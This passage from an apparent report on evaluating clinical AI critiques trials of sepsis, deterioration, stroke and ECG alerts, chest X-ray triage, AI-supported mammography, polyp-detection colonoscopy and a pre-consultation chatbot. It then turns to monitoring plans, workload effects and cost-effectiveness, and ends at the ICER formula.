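The best-known evidence that a sepsis alert saves lives comes from TREWS. The alert goes to the treating clinician, who should open a page explaining it and record whether the patient has sepsis. *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes after implementation of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system for sepsis* (Adams et al., 2022) analysed 6,877 patients with sepsis whose alert came before they started antibiotics. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (a relative reduction of 18.7%) among patients whose clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than among the rest.

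Every one of these patients had an alert, so the study compares prompt confirmation with late or no confirmation, not TREWS with care without it. The two groups also differed in ways that could affect survival. Clinicians at these hospitals were more likely to dismiss alerts that came in the evening or at night, and alerts for patients with sepsis who lacked the usual symptoms or were severely ill in other ways. They were less likely to respond in time after a day with many alerts. Patients with obvious sepsis on a quiet morning were therefore more likely to get a prompt confirmation, and they might have done better anyway.

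An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose 1,000 patients have typical sepsis with a 10% risk of death, and 1,000 have atypical sepsis with a 25% risk. Clinicians promptly confirm 70% of the typical cases and 30% of the atypical ones, and confirmation makes no difference to survival:

| | Deaths with prompt confirmation | Deaths without it |
|---|---|---|
| Typical sepsis | 70 of 700 | 30 of 300 |
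| Atypical sepsis | 75 of 300 | 175 of 700 |
| All patients | 145 of 1,000 (14.5%) | 205 of 1,000 (20.5%) |

Prompt confirmation of an alert appears to cut deaths by 29%, even though it had no effect on them. Statistical adjustment corrects this error only if the records include the factors that made some cases harder. Records usually include temperature and laboratory results, but not how many other patients the doctor was treating.

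After adjustment, the median time from a TREWS sepsis alert to an antibiotic order was 1.85 hours shorter when clinicians confirmed the alert within three hours than when they dismissed it or did not evaluate it. The alert may have caused some of this difference, but a doctor who is already convinced that a patient has sepsis will confirm the alert and would have ordered antibiotics without it.

*Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* has the same weakness, and the timing of arrests may also have skewed its comparison. Of 2,906 patients with a high-risk alert, staff reassessed or treated 1,409 within 24 hours. Cardiac arrests occurred in 1.06% of these patients (about 15) and 2.07% of the others (about 31). Anyone whose heart stopped before staff responded would be counted in the second group. If that happened to about 16 of the 31,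 it would account for the difference.

Comparing everyone who had an alert with similar patients whose alert stayed hidden avoids both problems. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a randomised comparison of this kind in a Thai emergency department. About 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group got antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% under standard care.

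### Sending alerts to the rapid response team

Ward doctors have to fit responding to an alert around their other work. RWJBarnabas Health, a New Jersey health system, also alerts its rapid response teams, the critical care staff who come to the bedside when a ward patient suddenly gets worse. The alerts are based on the Epic Deterioration Index, which recalculates each patient's risk every 15 minutes from vital signs, laboratory results, nursing assessments and age. When the score passes 60, the team gets a message on its mobile devices and should assess the patient quickly. The software withholds the message if the patient is already receiving intensive care or comfort care, or has had a rapid response or sepsis alert in the past six hours (Pennic, 2026, *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*).

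Nahass, Hanna and colleagues (2026) compared high-risk patients before and after the alerts began at 11 hospitals, 23,132 patients in all. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* gives the main results:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk patients who died in hospital | 23.1% | 18.6% |
| High-risk stays in which staff activated the team | 25.3% | 37.5% |

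Transfers to intensive care did not increase significantly. The odds of death fell by 24% before adjustment for patients' risk and by 18% after it. Measured differences between the patients therefore explain about a quarter of the apparent improvement, and unmeasured differences could explain more.

The extra team activations seem too few to account for the rest. An 18% fall in the odds means about 33 fewer deaths per 1,000 high-risk patients, but there were only 122 more stays with an activation per 1,000. Activations would have had to prevent a death in more than one in four of those extra stays. Teams may also have reached some patients sooner than before. The researchers credit a combination of staff education, greater awareness, alerts in the health record and automatic messages, and a before-and-after study can't separate their effects.

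The way patients entered the study could also lower the death rate. Suppose 1,000 patients reach a score of 60 before the change and 231 die. Nurses then learn about the index and check vital signs more often, so another 242 patients reach 60 because of brief abnormal readings, and none of them die. The death rate falls to 231 of 1,242, or 18.6%, even though no lives were saved. Risk adjustment should remove some of this effect. Counting deaths among all admitted patients would avoid it entirely, because the number admitted doesn't depend on the score.

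Even with automatic messages, 62.5% of high-risk stays had no team activation. Some of these patients were probably already in intensive care or had chosen comfort care, and staff may have judged that others did not need a visit. An evaluator would want to know how many messages the software sent, how many it withheld and why, and how long the team took to arrive.

The Epic deterioration index is not especially accurate. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic deterioration index falls short* reports that it had one of the lowest AUCs, 0.808, in a comparison of six warning scores at seven Yale New Haven hospitals. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports a similar average, 0.79, from a meta-analysis. If the fall in deaths at RWJBarnabas is real, an ordinary score with a well-organised response was enough to produce it. But sending alerts to a team does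 not guarantee a benefit. Nadler (2016), in *Effects of a Rapid Response System Driven by Real-time Automated Clinical Alerts*, concluded that adding automated alerts to an earlier rapid response system had only marginal effects.

*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) used a stronger design to study the same index at Stanford's hospital. The alert went to a patient's nurse and physician, who were supposed to assess the patient together. The researchers compared patients who scored just above the alert threshold with those just below it, a method called regression discontinuity. Patients in the two groups should be much alike, except that only those above the threshold set off an alert. The alert was associated with a 10.4-percentage-point drop in the share of patients who had a rapid response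 activation, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest. The 95% confidence interval ran from about 1 to 20 points, and the result applies only to patients near the threshold.

Gallo and colleagues counted a rapid response activation as a bad outcome, while RWJBarnabas treated more activations as a sign that the alert was working. Either choice can be reasonable. Activations may fall because nurses and doctors treat patients early enough not to need the team, but they could also fall because staff failed to call for help. A rise or fall in activations therefore doesn't show by itself whether patients benefited.

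### Trials that randomised the alert

The link between speed and health is clearer for stroke alerts. *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* (Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2023) tested software that checks brain scans for a blocked large artery. Doctors can treat such a blockage with thrombectomy, which means removing the clot through a catheter. Within minutes of a scan, the software alerted the stroke clinicians and radiologists through a group messaging app so they could check the images and prepare for the procedure.

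Four Houston hospitals switched the software on in random order. The time from arrival to the start of the procedure fell by 11.2 minutes (95% confidence interval 4.2 to 18.2), from a median of 100 minutes beforehand. Four hospitals allow only 24 possible orders, so some other change during the rollout could have contributed to the reduction.

The trial included 243 patients, far too few to show an effect on disability. The odds ratio for living independently afterwards was 1.3, with a confidence interval from 0.42 to 4.0. *Time to Treatment With Endovascular Thrombectomy and Outcomes From Ischemic Stroke* (Saver et al., 2016) used data from other trials to estimate that restoring blood flow 15 minutes sooner lets 25 more of every 1,000 treated patients live independently. If the same relationship holds, saving 11.2 minutes would let about 19 more per 1,000 live independently. Detecting a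 difference that small would take roughly 10,000 patients in each group.

*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in Taiwan that was large enough to look for an effect on deaths, with 39 physicians and 15,965 patients. An AI read each patient's electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and estimated the risk of death. In the intervention group, physicians received the AI's report and a warning message about any high-risk patient, then decided whether the patient needed more tests or closer care.

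Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the intervention group had died, compared with 4.3% of controls. The hazard ratio, which compares the rate of death over time, was 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99). The upper limit is close to 1, so this result alone is not strong evidence. But the reduction was concentrated in patients with high-risk ECGs (hazard ratio 0.69), whose physicians received the warnings. High-risk patients in the intervention group also received more intensive care, so the alert may have helped by prompting that care.

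A larger trial found a bigger effect with a less specific alert. In *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration*, Rossetti and colleagues (2025) randomised 74 hospital units in two US health systems to use a warning score called CONCERN or continue usual care. The score is based on patterns in nurses' notes and measurements, such as extra checks on a patient in the middle of the night. Nurses and doctors could see it in the health record as green, yellow or red, and decided for themselves how to respond.

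Among about 60,000 admissions, 0.55% of patients on units with the score died in hospital, compared with 0.95% on the other units, a difference of one death per 250 patients, according to NEJM Journal Watch. After adjustment, the hazard ratio for death was 0.64. Patients on units with the score also went home sooner, but their rate of unplanned transfers to intensive care was 25% higher.

CONCERN uses clinicians' own suspicions by design. It can alert the doctor or the nurse on the next shift to a nurse's growing concern, unlike a sepsis alert that repeats what the doctor already suspects.

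The reduction of more than a third in deaths in the CONCERN trial is still large for a coloured marker with no required response, and a trial in other health systems would show whether it holds there. Intensive care transfers rose in the trial while deaths fell, which would make sense if the patients who moved needed intensive care, so fewer transfers are not a success in themselves. Pennic says that stable intensive care transfers at RWJBarnabas proved that earlier bedside visits prevent unnecessary escalation.

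### Monitoring an alert after adoption

A successful trial doesn't guarantee that an alert will keep working. Staff change, wards get busier, and a model can lose accuracy as patients, equipment or record-keeping change (model drift). In September 2025 the FDA requested public comment on how to measure the performance of AI-enabled medical devices in real use, including how to detect, assess and reduce changes in performance over time. It also asked which measures and data sources to use, what should trigger a response, and how clinicians interact with the software. The comment period closed on 1 December 2025. The request did not itself require manufacturers or hospitals to monitor anything.

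Checking only for drift would miss many failures. Dutta and colleagues calculated their model's AUC every week from March to August 2024 and found no drift, but no clinician saw the model's scores. On a live ward, the AUC could stay steady while the share of alerts that staff answered fell from 80% to 40%, which would remove about half of the benefit. Managers at the Kenyan clinics that used AI Consult tracked unresolved alerts, so they found a problem of this kind within a month and responded with coaching.

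Hospitals should decide before launch which results would lead them to change the alert or switch it off. Otherwise, people who have spent a year on a project can always find a reason to give it a few more months. For a ward alert that fires 100 times a week, the plan might look like this:

| Measure | Expected | Result that triggers action | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts answered within 30 minutes | 80% | Below 68% in one week, or below 72% in two consecutive weeks | Find the wards or shifts involved; change who gets the alert |
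| Median time from alert to treatment, among patients who need it | 60 minutes | Over 90 minutes for a month | Look for delays in ordering, pharmacy or staffing |
| Alerts per week | 100 | Over 150 for a month | Check for data faults; review the threshold |
| Deteriorating patients who had an earlier alert | 60% | Below 50% over three months | Retrain or replace the model |
| Patients treated unnecessarily after an alert | 5 a week | Over 10 a week for a month | Suspend the alert until the cause is clear |
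| Extra patients treated on time, compared with wards without the alert | 10 per 100 | Fewer than 3 per 100 after a year | Switch the alert off |

The limits have to allow for chance. If staff still answer 80% of alerts on average, the weekly rate will fall below 72% in about one week in 50, but rarely two weeks in a row. Monthly deaths vary too much to serve as an early warning. A hospital that averages 10 deaths a month among flagged patients could easily have 4 in one month and 17 in another with no change in care.

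To count missed cases, reviewers have to start with patients who deteriorated, such as those who had an unplanned transfer to intensive care, and check whether an alert came first. If they reviewed only alerts, they would miss patients who never had one. The table does not list positive predictive value as a reason to stop, because successful treatment can make correct warnings look like false alarms.

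Formal trials can lack stopping rules too. Rossetti and colleagues marked interim analyses and stopping guidelines as not applicable in the reporting checklist for their year-long trial. The trial turned out well, but under the same plan a harmful alert could have run for the full year.

The last row of the table requires a comparison group, which a hospital loses once every ward has the alert. The hospital could keep a comparison group by introducing the alert in stages, or it could repeat each year Gallo and colleagues' comparison of patients just above and just below the alert threshold. The second option doesn't withhold the alert from anyone who would normally get it, but a single hospital may need several years of data to get a useful answer.

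## Measuring workload, waiting times and further procedures

Hospital alerts add to the work of the staff who answer them, and other clinical AI moves work from one group of staff to another. Software that helps radiologists read scans faster can lengthen the queue at the biopsy clinic. An evaluation that covers only the step where staff use the AI will count the time saved there but miss any delay that follows.

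### Faster reading and a full biopsy clinic

Suppose a hospital takes five working days to read a scan, and two patients a day turn out to need a biopsy. The biopsy clinic has two slots a day, which are always full, and 30 people are already waiting, so each new patient waits 15 working days (30 ÷ 2). The hospital then buys AI that cuts the reading time to one day.

Before the purchase, ten people who needed a biopsy were still waiting for someone to read their scans (two a day for five days). Afterwards there are only two, because the other eight have joined the biopsy queue, which now holds 38 people:

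| Working days | Before AI | Faster reading | Faster reading and 10% more referrals, after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan to reading | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Reading to biopsy | 15 | 19 | 44 |
| Total | 20 | 20 | 45 |

In the last column, the AI also finds more patients who need a biopsy. The clinic gets 2.2 referrals a day but has only two slots a day, so the waiting list grows by 50 people over 250 working days. In practice, managers would probably add slots, or doctors would become choosier about whom they refer. An evaluator should record those responses too, because the AI caused them.

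If the clinic had spare slots, patients would get the full benefit of the four days saved. Even a full clinic could help people with cancer by seeing the patients with the most suspicious scans first, but others would then wait longer and the average would stay at 20 days. Evaluators should therefore report waiting times separately for people who turn out to have the disease. Before the hospital buys anything, they should also find out how long patients wait at each step and whether the next step has unused capacity.

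### Chest X-rays and lung cancer

English guidance recommends a CT scan within 72 hours of a suspicious chest X-ray, preferably on the same day. In April 2025, the median wait was two days for a report on an X-ray requested in primary care and 15 days for a chest CT. These figures come from *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether AI could shorten the waits.

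Their trial, LungIMPACT, ran at five NHS trusts. The software, qXR, analysed every X-ray in both groups, and whoever wrote the report could see its findings. On randomly chosen days, it also flagged abnormal X-rays in the worklist so that staff could report them first. The median times were:

| | AI prioritisation on | AI prioritisation off |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray to report | 34 hours | 47 hours |
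| X-ray to CT, all CTs | 53 days | 53 days |
| X-ray to CT, for CTs within 14 days | 8 days | 8 days |
| X-ray to lung cancer diagnosis | 44 days | 46 days |
| X-ray to start of cancer treatment | 76 days | 72.5 days |

Only the time to report changed significantly. The 13 hours saved were about 1% of the 46 days it took to reach a diagnosis, so patients would hardly have noticed even if they had been diagnosed 13 hours sooner. Faster reporting could have made a real difference only by getting patients a CT before they went home, and that almost never happened. With prioritisation, 88 people had a same-day CT, compared with 84 without it.

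Woznitza and colleagues overstate the result for time to diagnosis when they call the lack of effect conclusive. With 558 cancers, the 95% confidence interval runs from 17% shorter to 16% longer, roughly a week either way. The result for time to CT is more precise, but it includes thousands of scans unrelated to the X-ray, which is why the median time to CT is longer than the time to diagnosis.

Limiting the analysis to CTs within 14 days removes most of the unrelated scans, but it can also hide an effect, because a tool could get more people scanned within two weeks without changing the median wait among them. This may have happened in LungIMPACT, where 1,452 of 42,833 patients (3.4%) had a CT within 14 days with prioritisation, compared with 1,314 of 44,112 (3.0%) without it. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, although it was not one of the trial's planned comparisons. AuntMinnie's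 *Chest x-ray AI triage makes a difference in lung cancer CT routing* reported that interim results had also pointed to a difference in CT timing. But the prioritisation group had no more cancers diagnosed (269, compared with 289), so the extra scans may have added work with little benefit. An evaluator should report the share of all patients who had a CT by a fixed date as well as the average wait among those who had one.

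An earlier trial without AI had a very different result. *Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of X-rays of the chest from general practice* (Woznitza, Ghimire and colleagues, 2022) studied 8,682 X-rays at one London hospital. In randomly chosen sessions, a radiographer reported each X-ray before the patient left and offered a same-day CT if the X-ray looked suspicious. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 32 days in those sessions and 63 days in the others.

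The hospital's standard reports already took a median of only one hour, so faster reporting can't explain a gain of a month. The gain more likely came from patients still being in the building, where they could have a CT straight away. The trial included only 49 people with cancer, and the slowest quarter of patients waited at least 70 days even with immediate reporting, so the true gain could be much smaller than a month. Still, the two trials suggest that hospitals should arrange same-day CTs before they pay for software to reorder the X-ray queue.

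Some hospitals have introduced AI and a new pathway together. LungIMPACT describes a Scottish hospital where the average time to treatment fell from 58 to 51 days after it began using AI. The hospital had also added a radiologist, administrative support and a member of staff to guide patients through the pathway. A trial could isolate the AI's effect by giving both groups the faster pathway but only one group the AI. A second randomised trial of AI prioritisation, in Glasgow, was still under way when LungIMPACT was published.

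LungIMPACT also shows how much checking AI can create. The software and the final report disagreed on 28,261 X-rays, or 30% of the total, and experts reviewed 26,505 of them. Of those reviewed, 4,994 (19%) had findings that needed action. The paper's abstract gives this number as 6,750, but that includes the 1,756 X-rays that nobody reviewed. Staff said they could dismiss most false alarms quickly.

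Because both groups had the AI's findings, the trial can't show whether using AI is better than not using it. There may be some room for improvement. In 53 of the people with cancer, the AI marked the X-ray as abnormal but the report called it normal. Their median time to diagnosis was 106 days, compared with 38 days when the AI and the report both called the X-ray abnormal. However, the researchers know of only a few clear mistakes among those 53 reports, so following the AI more often would also have sent many healthy people for a CT.

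### Breast screening in the MASAI trial

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe how the MASAI trial used AI to reduce that work. Software called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the software marked suspicious areas on mammograms scoring 8 or more. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

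The trial randomised 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, reported the cancers found and the workload. The final results, in *The Lancet*, came from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*:

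| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next scheduled screening. These cancers tend to be more aggressive than those found at screening. Their number is also a better measure of a screening programme than the number of cancers it detects. More intensive screening nearly always detects more cancers, but some of the extra ones would never have caused harm. Interval cancers are found without screening, so a fall in their number is much more likely to mean that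 women benefit.

The trial mainly aimed to show that AI-supported reading was non-inferior to standard reading, meaning worse by no more than a margin set in advance. The researchers set the margin at 20% more interval cancers, weighing the risk of missed cancers against the reading workload. Interval cancer rates were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper limit is just below the margin of 1.20, so AI-supported reading was non-inferior.

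The best single estimate is that AI reduced interval cancers by 12%, but the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more, so passing the test does not mean that AI reduced them. An 18% increase would be about three more interval cancers per 10,000 women. Whether that would be acceptable in return for less reading is a judgement that can't be made from the statistics alone. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75, compared with 89) or of a more aggressive subtype (43, compared with 59). Those differences favour AI but are small enough to be due to chance.

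The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant but is hard to interpret, because finding harmless cancers also raises sensitivity. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the sum of those cancers and the interval cancers, so for the AI group it is 338 ÷ (338 + 82), or 80.5%. If the AI had found 65 extra harmless cancers and prevented no interval cancers, sensitivity would still have risen from 73.8% to 77.9%.

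### Overdiagnosis and deaths

Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Doctors diagnosed one kind or the other in 420 women in the AI group and 355 in the control group. Some of the 65 extra cancers may be due to chance. The rest are either cancers that would have appeared later, which the AI caught early, or cases of overdiagnosis.

The types of cancer offer some reassurance. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, mostly small and with no spread to the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ, meaning they had not grown into the surrounding tissue. About half of those were high-grade, and there was no increase in the lowest grade, which is the most likely to be harmless. An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, interpreted the results as a sign of real benefit rather than overdiagnosis. That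 may be right, but a small invasive cancer can also be overdiagnosed, especially in an older woman who dies of something else first.

Lång and colleagues expect later screening rounds to help answer the question. If the AI found cancers early, radiologists should find fewer in the same women next time, and the control group's total should catch up. If the AI found harmless cancers, the gap should remain. This test works only if the control group is still screened without AI, but Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many Swedish regions have begun to introduce AI. Once both groups are screened with it, the control group's total would catch up even if the extra cancers were harmless.

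The trial can't show whether AI prevents deaths from breast cancer. If 4 in every 1,000 women in the control group died of the disease over ten years, detecting a 20% reduction would take about 88,000 women in each group, far more than MASAI had. Cost-effectiveness is still unknown, as a Barcelona breast radiologist pointed out in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026).

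### Where the radiologists' time went

The number of readings fell by 44.2% in the full trial, compared with 44.3% in the interim analysis of the first 80,000 women. The researchers counted readings but did not time them. At their assumed speed of 50 mammograms an hour, 48,444 fewer readings would save about 970 hours. Reading might be slower when one person decides alone and has to check the AI's marks, but each reading would have to take 79% longer to cancel out the saving.

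More recalls also mean more work for the same scarce specialists. If each of the 83 extra recalls took a radiologist half an hour, they would take about 42 hours in total, a small fraction of the time saved. Almost all of the increase in recalls was matched by an increase in cancers found, which is close to the best result a screening programme could achieve. A hospital would still need enough biopsy slots and operating time for the additional patients, and the time radiologists save would provide these only if managers moved staff to the services with queues.

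Another programme might not get the same saving. MASAI used one AI product, one make of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists at a single reading centre. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so there is no second reading to drop.

A radiologist read every mammogram in MASAI, so the trial doesn't show that it would be safe to leave low-scoring mammograms unread. Programmes may still be tempted to do so, because radiologists found only six cancers among the 30,464 mammograms that scored 1 to 7 in the interim analysis. Leaving those unread would remove about two-thirds of the remaining readings.

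### More polyps and more colonoscopies

During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes polyps. AI can mark possible polyps on the screen as the camera moves. The usual measure of colonoscopy quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a common type of polyp that can turn into cancer.

*Impact of AI-aided colonoscopy in clinical practice* reports that AI raised the adenoma detection rate from 40% to 54% in an Italian trial, mostly by finding polyps smaller than 9 mm. The paper's own randomised trial found no significant improvement in that rate. Less experienced doctors had a rate of 27% without AI and 42% with it, but the trial included too few of their patients to rule out chance. Experienced doctors had a rate of 43% without AI and 44% with it.

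Most small adenomas never become cancer, but finding one can bring a patient back sooner. Under US guidelines, people with one or two small adenomas return after 7 to 10 years, compared with 10 years for people with none. If a clinic uses the 7-year interval and every adenoma is small, each 100 patients need about 11.7 repeat colonoscopies a year at a detection rate of 40% and about 12.3 at 54%, an increase of 5%. Under European guidelines, most people with a few small adenomas return to routine screening, so the same AI might add almost no repeat procedures there. Under either set of guidelines, each extra polyp takes time to remove and goes to a laboratory.

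Guideline bodies disagree on whether the benefit of polyp-detection AI is worth the extra work. In 2025, a panel convened by *The BMJ* made a weak recommendation against its routine use, and the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy made a weak recommendation in favour. The American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation. No trial has yet shown how many cancers the AI prevents, so each panel's position depends largely on how it weighs a small, uncertain benefit against the burden of more procedures. Evaluators can help by reporting large and small adenomas separately and counting how many patients come back early because of them.

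### Do doctors lose skill?

A Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that experienced doctors did without AI at four centres in the three months before the centres introduced AI and the three months after. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. If the doctors had come to rely on the software, patients would be worse off whenever it was unavailable.

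The study compared 795 colonoscopies before with 648 after, so the fall is probably not due to chance alone. But it was a before-and-after comparison, and the patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas. One of the study's results supports that explanation, because even when doctors used AI in the later period, the rate was 25.3%, below the original 28.4%.

The doctors were also busier. The number of colonoscopies in the study, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, and a doctor in a hurry is likely to miss more polyps. Even if AI did cause the fall in detection, it may have done so by making doctors less attentive when they worked without it. That would still harm patients but would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

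Training with AI might help beginners learn colonoscopy. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies, but the study was retrospective and included only six doctors. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, examined both effects in a prospective trial of doctors with different levels of experience.

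The clearest way to test whether using AI weakens doctors' own detection skills would be to randomise them to work with or without it for several months, then have all of them work without it and compare their detection rates. A hospital that can't run such a trial could at least schedule some AI-free days and track the detection rate, the number of procedures and the time spent on each. A fall in the detection rate would matter more where doctors often have to work without the software.

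### A chatbot before the specialist visit

AI can also move work from doctors to patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot called PreA at two large hospitals in western China, where many patients see a specialist without first seeing a primary care doctor. Patients answer PreA's questions about their symptoms and history on a phone, and it then writes the specialist a report with possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The researchers randomised patients in the waiting room to use PreA alone, use it with help from staff, or not use it, and analysed 2,069 of them.

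Consultations were 28.7% shorter for patients who used the chatbot alone than for those who did not use it. Adding the other steps gives a fuller picture:

| Average minutes per patient | Chatbot alone | No chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Patient uses the chatbot | 3.51 | 0 |
| Specialist reads the report | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Consultation | 3.14 | 4.41 |
| Specialist's total time | 3.39 | 4.48 |
| Patient's total time | 6.65 | 4.41 |

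The specialist saves about 1.1 minutes per patient, or 24%, while the patient spends 2.2 minutes more. The extra time may not be much of a burden for someone already in a waiting room. Help from staff did not change the length of the consultation, so a hospital would not need to pay for that help.

In *Co-designed, patient-facing large language models for primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Basu, 2026), specialists rated care coordination at 3.69 out of 5 with the chatbot and 1.73 without it. They were rating how helpful the report was, and the control group's report contained only the patient's age and sex, so almost any summary would have scored better. Patients also found communication easier with the chatbot (3.99, compared with 3.44), but they knew whether they had used it. For these reasons, Basu considers consultation time the most robust of the three main outcomes.

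Specialists in the trial also saw more patients per shift than similar colleagues outside it (28.5, compared with 24.8), but this comparison was not randomised. On average, each of the 111 specialists saw about 12 chatbot users in the whole trial, which would save about 14 minutes in total. That is enough time for three or four extra patients, so the chatbot could explain the gap if all 12 users came in one shift, but not if they were spread over several.

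Waiting times were similar, at 33.5 minutes for patients of specialists in the trial and 34.7 minutes for patients of the comparison group. For this analysis, Tao and colleagues chose comparison doctors who saw a similar number of patients per shift, so the shorter consultations in the trial should have led to shorter waits. The matching also weakens their argument that the result is good because the trial specialists were seeing more patients. Perhaps too few patients used the chatbot for it to shorten the queue, or something other than the consultation was causing the delay.

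A shorter visit does not necessarily mean better care, especially when visits last only four minutes to begin with. A sample of the doctors' notes showed no clear difference in the number of diagnoses, tests or treatments, so there is no sign that the chatbot's suggestions led to extra procedures. But, as Basu points out, the trial did not measure whether diagnoses were correct or whether patients had to come back. If the first visit misses something and the patient has to return, two 3.4-minute visits take more of the specialist's time than one 4.5-minute visit. A newer trial, *AI pre-consultation support in outpatient clinics* (AEA RCT Registry), is scheduled to run until April 2026, and its main outcomes include diagnostic accuracy, doctors' reliance on AI and consultation time.

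## Measuring costs and value for money

Shorter consultations or quicker scan reports may not reduce spending, and may increase it elsewhere in the health service. An economic evaluation adds up the changes in spending along the care pathway and compares the total with patients' health gains. The evaluator decides whose costs to include, lists them, chooses how many years to cover, and compares the AI-enabled pathway with a realistic alternative.

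### Whose costs count

The perspective of an economic evaluation determines whose costs it counts. A hospital's perspective covers its own spending, and a payer's covers what an insurer or government pays. A societal perspective adds costs that fall on patients and families, such as travel and lost wages. A review of 18 economic evaluations of AI eye screening, *Health Economic Considerations for the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, found that nine took the health system's perspective and five took society's.

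Patients' costs can be larger than the cost of the test. In one model of rural China, AI screening cost $1.45 per person and screening by an ophthalmologist cost $3.21, but each trip cost the patient $3.76 in transport and lost income. An evaluation that left out the $3.76 would greatly underestimate the cost of false alarms.

A tool can also be good value for a health system but poor value for the clinic that buys it. The review's only evaluation from the provider's perspective used US Medicare payments and concluded that they did not encourage practices to adopt AI eye screening. *Why AI Is Good for Our Health but May Hurt Our Wallets* (Jain, Cheatham and colleagues, 2024) cites an analysis in which private insurers paid about 2.8 times as much as public programmes for the same AI reading of retinal photographs. A clinic with mostly privately insured patients might therefore profit from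 the software while one serving older or poorer patients loses money on it.

### Listing the costs

| Cost | What to include |
|---|---|
| Licence | Fees per patient, user or site, and likely price rises |
| Integration | Connecting the software to cameras and health records, and repeating the work after upgrades |
| Staff time | Training, taking photographs, entering data, explaining results |
| Checking | Reviewing outputs, dismissing false alarms, monitoring accuracy |
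| Failures | Repeat photographs, and human grading during an outage |
| Later care | Further tests, specialist visits and treatment, minus any treatment avoided |

Some of these costs stay the same however many patients a clinic sees. In a US model of eye screening for children with diabetes, a site's costs were $10,000 for the software, $3,000 for integration, $10,000 for support and $2,800 for space. That comes to $258 per child if the site screens 100 children in its first year, but $26 if it screens 1,000. The alternative, an examination by an eye care provider, cost $172, so the site would have to screen at least 150 children to break even, before counting its staff's time.

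The fee for running a language model is often the smallest part of the cost of using it. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports a total fee of $7.81 for 1,469 visits to Kenyan clinics, about half a cent per visit. If a clinician earns $3 an hour, one minute spent reading the output costs 5 cents. This is nearly ten times the fee per visit and more than the $0.04 per patient in the later Kenyan trial.

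Fees per use can still add up in a large hospital. *Generative AI costs in large healthcare systems, an example in revenue cycle* describes billing software that processes up to 2,200 notes a day in a single area of work. At the GPT-4.1 prices in that paper, asking one question about a typical note costs about 0.7 cents, or roughly $5,500 a year at that volume. Asking a separate question about each note for each of 200 groups of billing codes would cost about $1.1 million a year.

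AI can look cheaper than it is when a study counts only some of the costs. *Application of Large Language Models in Complex Clinical Cases* compares a meeting of specialists, at about $140 per case, with a $20 chatbot subscription and reports an 85% cost reduction. But a subscription covers many cases, so its price can't be compared directly with a cost per case. The comparison also leaves out the time a doctor would spend entering the case and checking the answer, and the cost of treating a patient wrongly. The paper describes open-source models as potentially free, although a hospital would have to pay for computers and staff to run them.

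### Putting a value on health

Economists often measure health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which combine length and quality of life. A year in full health counts as 1 QALY, and a year in worse health counts as less. Suppose a woman will live ten more years, and each year with poor sight counts as 0.85 QALYs. If treatment preserves enough of her sight to raise each year to 0.90, she will have 9.0 QALYs instead of 8.5, a gain of 0.5.

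The incremental cost-effectiveness ratio (ICER) is the extra cost of one pathway over another divided by its extra health benefit:

ICER = (C₁ − C₀) ÷ (E₁ − E₀)

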